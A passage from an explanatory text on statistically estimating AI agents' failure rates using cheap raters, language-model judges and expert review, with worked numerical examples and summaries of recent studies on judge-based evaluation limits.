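When an organisation compares two agents, it needs careful ratings for a subset of each agent's reports. In an earlier example, raters gave agent B's long reports an extra 0.3 points for length, so B appeared better than A when it was slightly worse. A correction estimated on A's reports would not remove that advantage. For the same reason, a correction estimated for last year's model may not suit this year's.

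Small subsets can also be misleading when missed failures are rare. If careful raters find no failures among 172 transcripts that cheap raters passed, the formula sets the miss rate to zero, although a rate of up to 1.7% is consistent with the data.

The method also doesn't produce a correct verdict on each transcript. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, 800 got only a cheap rating, and cheap raters passed 678 of those. About 63 of these passes are probably failures, but the ratings don't show which ones. The method is therefore acceptable for estimating how often an agent fails, but not for finding every failure before customers do.

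### When the cheap rater is a language model

A model's rating can cost less than a hundredth of an expert's, so even a weak correlation may be worth using. But even if the model rates so many transcripts that the second term of the variance becomes negligible, the variance is still σ²(1 − r²)/n. The model's ratings therefore reduce the number of careful ratings needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²).

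*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no ratings of randomly chosen outputs. It also shows that if the judge is right no more often than the system it judges, r² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the careful ratings.

For example, suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks and a model judge gives the right verdict on 90% of both the successes and the failures. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and also 90 of the 900 successes, so half of its flags are wrong. In this case r² is 0.39, so using the judge reduces the number of careful ratings needed by at most 39%.

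High agreement with the correct verdicts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of careful ratings needed. If a system fails on 5% of tasks, a judge that flags a random 5% of outputs agrees with the correct verdicts 90.5% of the time and reports the right failure rate. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the correct ones, so using them doesn't replace any careful ratings.

Dorner and colleagues also showed that an uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge would be right. Better systems also correctly answer more of the questions the judge would get wrong, but the judge marks those answers wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score.

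In experiments by Dorner and colleagues with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, yes-or-no judgments never reduced the number of careful labels needed by more than half, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit is less strict when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model may be unable to write a good research report but still able to check whether a report's sources exist. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to crowd workers. If their majority vote is right less often than the system they rate, their labels are worth little compared with careful ones.

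Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found even smaller savings in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On a set of text questions, the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, even if its ratings were free. On questions with images, it could not do so in any. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

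This poor result is partly due to the method. Choi and colleagues use human labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then calculate the model's accuracy from the share of answers the judge accepts. Double sampling also uses the accuracy observed among the human-labelled answers. With the best λ, it never needs more human labels than direct checking, although the judge may still cost more than it saves.

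A judge is more useful if it reports probabilities. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three models classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then compared using the models' full probabilities with using only the most likely category. In a regression analysis corrected with human labels, keeping the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%. Without human labels, probabilities helped in only five of the nine. Cheap human raters could also give their confidence with each verdict, which adds little to the time spent reading a long output.

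In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found that using all the available model judges gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate, once their votes were calibrated. This held on all four sets of paired answers tested, each with 38 to 174 judges. Every pair had a known answer. Li used half of the pairs to learn how much confidence each pattern of votes deserved and the other half to test the results. On RewardBench 2, the average penalty for giving the right answer too low a probability was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with the top five.

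Penalties this small mean that both panels chose the right answer in at least 97% of pairs, so the gain was mainly in how well the panels expressed their confidence. Weak judges helped because their disagreement marked the uncertain pairs, though before calibration, dropping them sometimes gave better results. Even the smallest of the four sets used about 175 labelled pairs for calibration, which would take about 73 hours to label at 25 minutes each.

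### Sending disputed transcripts to an expert

Careful raters can also correct individual verdicts if the organisation sends them the transcripts whose verdicts are most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labelled images and short texts, another estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the most suspicious cases. On most datasets, models trained on these labels came within 2% of the performance of models trained on human labels alone, with up to 90% less human work. The comparison treats the human labels as correct.

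Disagreement is the usual sign of a problem with human ratings. Suppose three cheap raters read each of 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 are failures. Each rater catches 40% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound transcripts, and their errors are independent. An expert then reads every transcript the raters disagree on.

| | Failures | Sound transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass it | 43 | 753 |
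| They disagree | 144 | 47 |
| All three flag it | 13 | 0 |

The expert finds 144 failures by reading only 191 transcripts. But the 43 failures that all three raters passed never reach the expert, so a more skilled expert would not find them either. Shared errors increase the number missed this way. If 50 of the 200 failures involve a misread unit that no cheap rater would notice, and each rater independently catches 40% of the other 150, the number rises to about 82.

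The remedy is to also send the expert a random sample of the transcripts the raters agreed on. In the example without shared errors, a random 100 of the 796 unanimous passes would contain about five failures. Each of these represents about eight failures among the 796, which gives an estimate of 43 missed failures with a standard error of 17. In total, the expert has then read 291 transcripts, corrected almost all of the disputed verdicts and estimated the overall failure rate with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Reading 291 transcripts chosen at random would give a standard error of 2.0 points and correct far fewer verdicts.

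The failures that the expert finds in outputs every cheap rater passed also show what those raters overlook, and the organisation can add this to their instructions.

The sample shouldn't concentrate too heavily on small groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 human labels. With the same number of answers from every group, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the error fell to 2.46 points. A plain random sample would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only when most of the labels went to the groups with most of the answers.

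### When careful raters are wrong too

All of these corrections move the result towards what the careful raters would have said. If careful raters catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of sound transcripts, a true failure rate of 20% looks to them like

0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%

The double-sampling estimate then approaches 22%, and collecting more ratings does not correct it. If the organisation knows the two error rates from another source, it can reverse the calculation: (22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 20%.

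The distortion can be much larger. Open-source maintainers recruited by METR accepted only 68% of human-written changes their projects had already merged. If a correction relied on equally strict reviewers, an agent whose work was always good enough to merge would appear to fail about a third of the time.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds another level of checking. An automated classifier labels everything, two people label a random subset, and an adjudicator reviews part of that subset. The adjudicator reviews most of the cases where the two people disagree, and each case where they agree also has a known chance of review. The method corrects the human labels using the adjudicator's decisions, then corrects the automated labels using the corrected human ones. It doesn't require the two people's errors to be independent.

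In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the human labels contained useful information. The adjudicator still defines the correct answer. Chew and Williams say that, for subjective questions, their method estimates what adjudication would have decided, which may differ from the truth.

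The most harmful errors are those that cheap and careful raters share, because comparing their ratings can't reveal them. If the careful rater also passes the library agent's run without checking whether 48 means days or hours, the cheap rater's pass looks correct. The careful rater has to use different evidence, such as the documentation or a new test that charges a fee on a book returned three days late.

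Careful raters also need to work without seeing the cheap ratings, because seeing them may make the cheap ratings look more accurate than they are. Erdem warns of the same problem when someone adjusts the cheap classifications after learning the true ones. The organisation should therefore collect and lock the cheap ratings before careful rating begins.
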